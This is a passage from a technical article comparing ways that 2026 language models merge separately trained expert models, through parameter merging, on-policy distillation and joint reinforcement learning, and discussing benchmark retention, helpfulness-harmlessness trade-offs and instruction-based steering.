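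The drawback of normalising is that it gives every reward the same spread, whether or not the differences matter. If a group's helpfulness scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, normalising can make those differences count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Dividing by the spread also made Karouzos and Aletras's joint adapters worse at comment rewriting.

### Why developers train experts separately

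The three 2026 models with the most detailed accounts, Beam, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, all start with separate experts, which their reports also call specialists or teachers. Motif Technologies had rewards from 13 domains, each with its own way of checking answers. It did not train one policy on all of them because some checks take much longer than others, the rewards vary by different amounts, and a failure in one domain could affect the rest. Instead, it grouped the domains into six reinforcement learning runs and trained a seventh expert, for software engineering, by supervised fine-tuning.

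*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the video company Kuaishou that recommends videos, products and advertisements, and can reason in writing before it does so. Reasoning helped when reinforcement learning covered a single domain, but when all domains were mixed, the model did better without reasoning. Kuaishou therefore trained on each domain first and combined the results afterwards.

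Like merging, separate training lets teams work independently. This may be its main attraction, but it isn't evidence that either method gives a better model.

### Parameter merging in released models

*Command A* (2025) describes a released model that Cohere built using parameter merging. Cohere fine-tuned expert models in areas such as code, safety and mathematics, and merged them into one model. From that model it trained a second set of experts by reinforcement learning, merged those too, and finished with more training on human preferences. Cohere chose the merging coefficients, and users can't change them. Because training continued after the last merge, we can't infer from the finished model's quality how much the merging lost.

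Developers also merge models for reasons unrelated to combining objectives. Upstage, a Korean company, merged four checkpoints from the end of one pre-training run and got a better base model than any of the four, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). However, it used distillation rather than merging to combine its twelve experts.

### Distillation from several experts

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation has become a common way to combine expert models into one. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use it. Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 were instead made by fine-tuning one model on answers that the experts wrote.

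The developer first trains the experts from a common model. Another copy of that model, or a close relative of it, becomes the student. The student answers a prompt, and the system routes the prompt to the expert for that kind of task. The expert doesn't write an answer of its own. It reads the student's answer and, at each position, computes how likely it would have made each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the expert's by minimising the average over positions of

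$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, with the expert in place of the reference policy.

According to Upstage, the student has to write the answers itself because an expert's answers don't contain the student's mistakes. A student that only imitates the expert's finished answers never learns what to do after making one.

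| | Beam | Solar Open 2 | Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 501 billion | 250 billion | 314 billion |
| Experts | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| What they cover | Agentic tasks and reasoning; alignment | Reasoning; agents and tools; preference and alignment | Mathematics, code and science, tool use, office work, software, long texts and abstention, chat |
| Experts per kind of prompt | One or both | One | One |
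| Tokens compared at each position | All possible tokens | All possible tokens | Only the token the student wrote |

None of the three adds an outside reward during this stage. Upstage argues that the experts' probabilities already reflect the rewards they trained on, and that an outside reward would need its own weight and give the student something to exploit. Without one, however, the student has less chance of surpassing its experts.

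Beam's routing has an interesting connection to the theory. Mathematics prompts always go to the agentic expert and safety prompts always go to the alignment expert, but for instruction following and long documents, each answer goes to either expert with equal probability. If the agentic expert has probability $r$, the student minimises

$$r\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{agentic}}) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{alignment}}),$$

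and the minimum at each position is the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{agentic}}^{\,r}\,\pi_{\text{alignment}}^{\,1-r}$. This is the formula for logit mixing, with $r$ as the weighting. Distillation therefore teaches one network to imitate a logit mix, which removes the extra pass through a second expert for every token.

A student trained this way inherits the error from mixing one token at a time. It also matches a model trained on the weighted reward only if the experts had the same KL penalty and reference policy. Developers have little reason to ensure this when their experts only cover different skills. Motif Technologies, for instance, adds a KL penalty only where an expert needs one.

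### How much the student keeps

Reflection compared the finished student model, Beam, with its two experts on 15 benchmarks. Beam outscored the better of the tested experts on 11 of them. Its largest loss was on a software engineering test, where it scored 40.2 against the agentic expert's 43.4. It gained most on a banking test, scoring 35.1 against the alignment expert's 26.0.

These results show that consolidation worked, but not that it worked better than the alternatives. Technical reports rarely publish the runs a developer decided against. Motif Technologies gives sensible reasons for not training one policy on all 13 domains, but does not report how such a policy would have scored. Reflection tried fine-tuning alone, including on answers from both experts, but this did not recover the experts' full performance. Such a finding depends heavily on how well a developer tunes the fine-tuning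 run, as Xie and colleagues showed by repeating four published comparisons. In the one closest to this setting, the published scores were 25.7 for fine-tuning and 31.2 for distillation. With a better learning rate and only correct expert answers as training data, fine-tuning reached 32.1 and distillation 32.6.

Their own experiments compare the methods under controlled conditions, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of experts. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other three agentic tasks. The table shows averages across the four models. The first two columns show how much of the experts' improvement over the starting model that the combined model retained, and the last shows the average change on other tasks, in points.

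| Method | Different skills | Three agentic tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reinforcement learning | 97.8% | 99.4% | −1.1 |
| Parameter merging, best version | 96.6% | 87.9% | −2.7 |
| Fine-tuning on experts' successful answers | 96.8% | 97.2% | −3.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.4% | 97.5% | −2.5 |

Distillation had no consistent advantage over fine-tuning, although it took many more GPU hours on the 8-billion-parameter model: 383 against 26 with the first set of experts, and 416 against 18 with the second. These figures exclude generating the experts' answers, which fine-tuning needs and can reuse. Parameter merging took minutes on a CPU, plus GPU time to test the candidates. It did almost as well as the other methods when the experts had different skills but worse when their skills overlapped, and it was weaker on the smallest model.

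Joint training did best on average, which counts against the argument that developers have to train experts separately. But these runs combined only three domains, so they don't show what would happen with 13, or when checking each answer takes an hour.

Parameter merging and distillation also work well together. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, trained five experts from a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, for areas such as reading documents and operating graphical interfaces. The starting model averaged 58.1 over the five areas. Merging the experts in equal proportions raised the average to 67.6 with no further training, a level the starting model needed 200 updates of distillation to reach. After 50 updates of distillation, the merged model scored 69.8, close to the 70.9 from using the best expert for each area.

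One model fine-tuned on data from several areas scored only 65.9. The experts had also been trained with reinforcement learning and that model had not, so the comparison isn't a fair test of joint training.

How developers train the experts affects what the student learns. In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared experts trained by reinforcement learning with experts of similar ability trained by supervised fine-tuning. On mobile phone tasks, the reinforcement learning expert succeeded 23.4% of the time and its student 24.2%, while the supervised fine-tuning expert succeeded 22.8% of the time and its student 19.9%. The experts trained by reinforcement learning had moved less far from the shared starting model, as Ren and colleagues also found when they merged parameters. Huang and colleagues think staying closer to the starting model makes these experts easier to learn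 from, though their evidence for this is correlational.

### Skills are not competing preferences

Most experts used to build released models specialise in a skill or domain, and skills conflict much less than preferences do. One policy can answer a geometry prompt like the mathematics expert and a database prompt like the programming expert, so keeping 97% of both experts' gains is a reasonable goal. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, can require different answers to the same prompt, and then no single policy can match both experts. High scores for consolidating skills are therefore weak evidence of how well merging covers a Pareto front.

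Developers who train experts separately usually settle conflicts between preferences inside one expert. Beam's alignment expert covers helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour, and Motif's chat expert covers dialogue quality, instruction following and safety. These developers therefore still rely on combined rewards for the trade-offs users disagree about.

Upstage has separate experts for safety, human preference, instruction following and abstention, but sends each prompt to only one of them. On a prompt labelled as a safety matter, the student learns from the safety expert, and the preference expert has no influence. The balance between these objectives therefore depends on how the developer sorts the prompts.

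The released model is a single point on the Pareto front. In Reflection's tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Some users would accept more risk for fewer refusals and others would want the opposite, but users can't adjust the balance. Reflection could change it by altering the routing probabilities and distilling again, which would take less compute than retraining the experts but would require a new run for each balance.

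### Steering by instruction

Users adjust released models mainly by telling them what they want. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make faithfulness to human intent its foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under the new version, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A user can therefore ask for shorter or blunter answers but can't override those boundaries.

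An instruction resembles the input of a conditioned policy, but it usually describes a result rather than a weighting. "Answer in under 100 words" works like a constraint, and compliance is easy to check. A 70% weight on brevity would only set how much to sacrifice on other objectives for a shorter answer, and the resulting length would depend on the trade-offs available to the model. Instructions can also apply to one topic or one turn of a conversation, which a fixed weighting can't express. But an instruction such as "be a bit more careful" has no agreed meaning, and the resulting answer isn't guaranteed to be the best available for that balance of objectives.

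Developers have to train models to follow such requests. Reflection puts explicit constraints in the developer's instructions for 70% of its single-turn tasks and in the user's message for the rest. It uses longer conversations to train the model to keep a standing instruction, apply it only under a stated condition, or replace it when the user changes their mind. Beam also has an adjustable reasoning effort, and its training penalises the effort used. This is the closest any of these three models comes to a dial between two objectives, although it trades quality against computing time and does not change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

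Consolidating experts into one model can make it follow instructions less reliably. Reflection worried that its student might switch between the experts' behaviours based on how a prompt looked, which it calls "split-braining". It tested this by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, and reasoning did not get significantly worse. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. A user who adds one line about format to a technical question may therefore still get the agentic expert's usual format.
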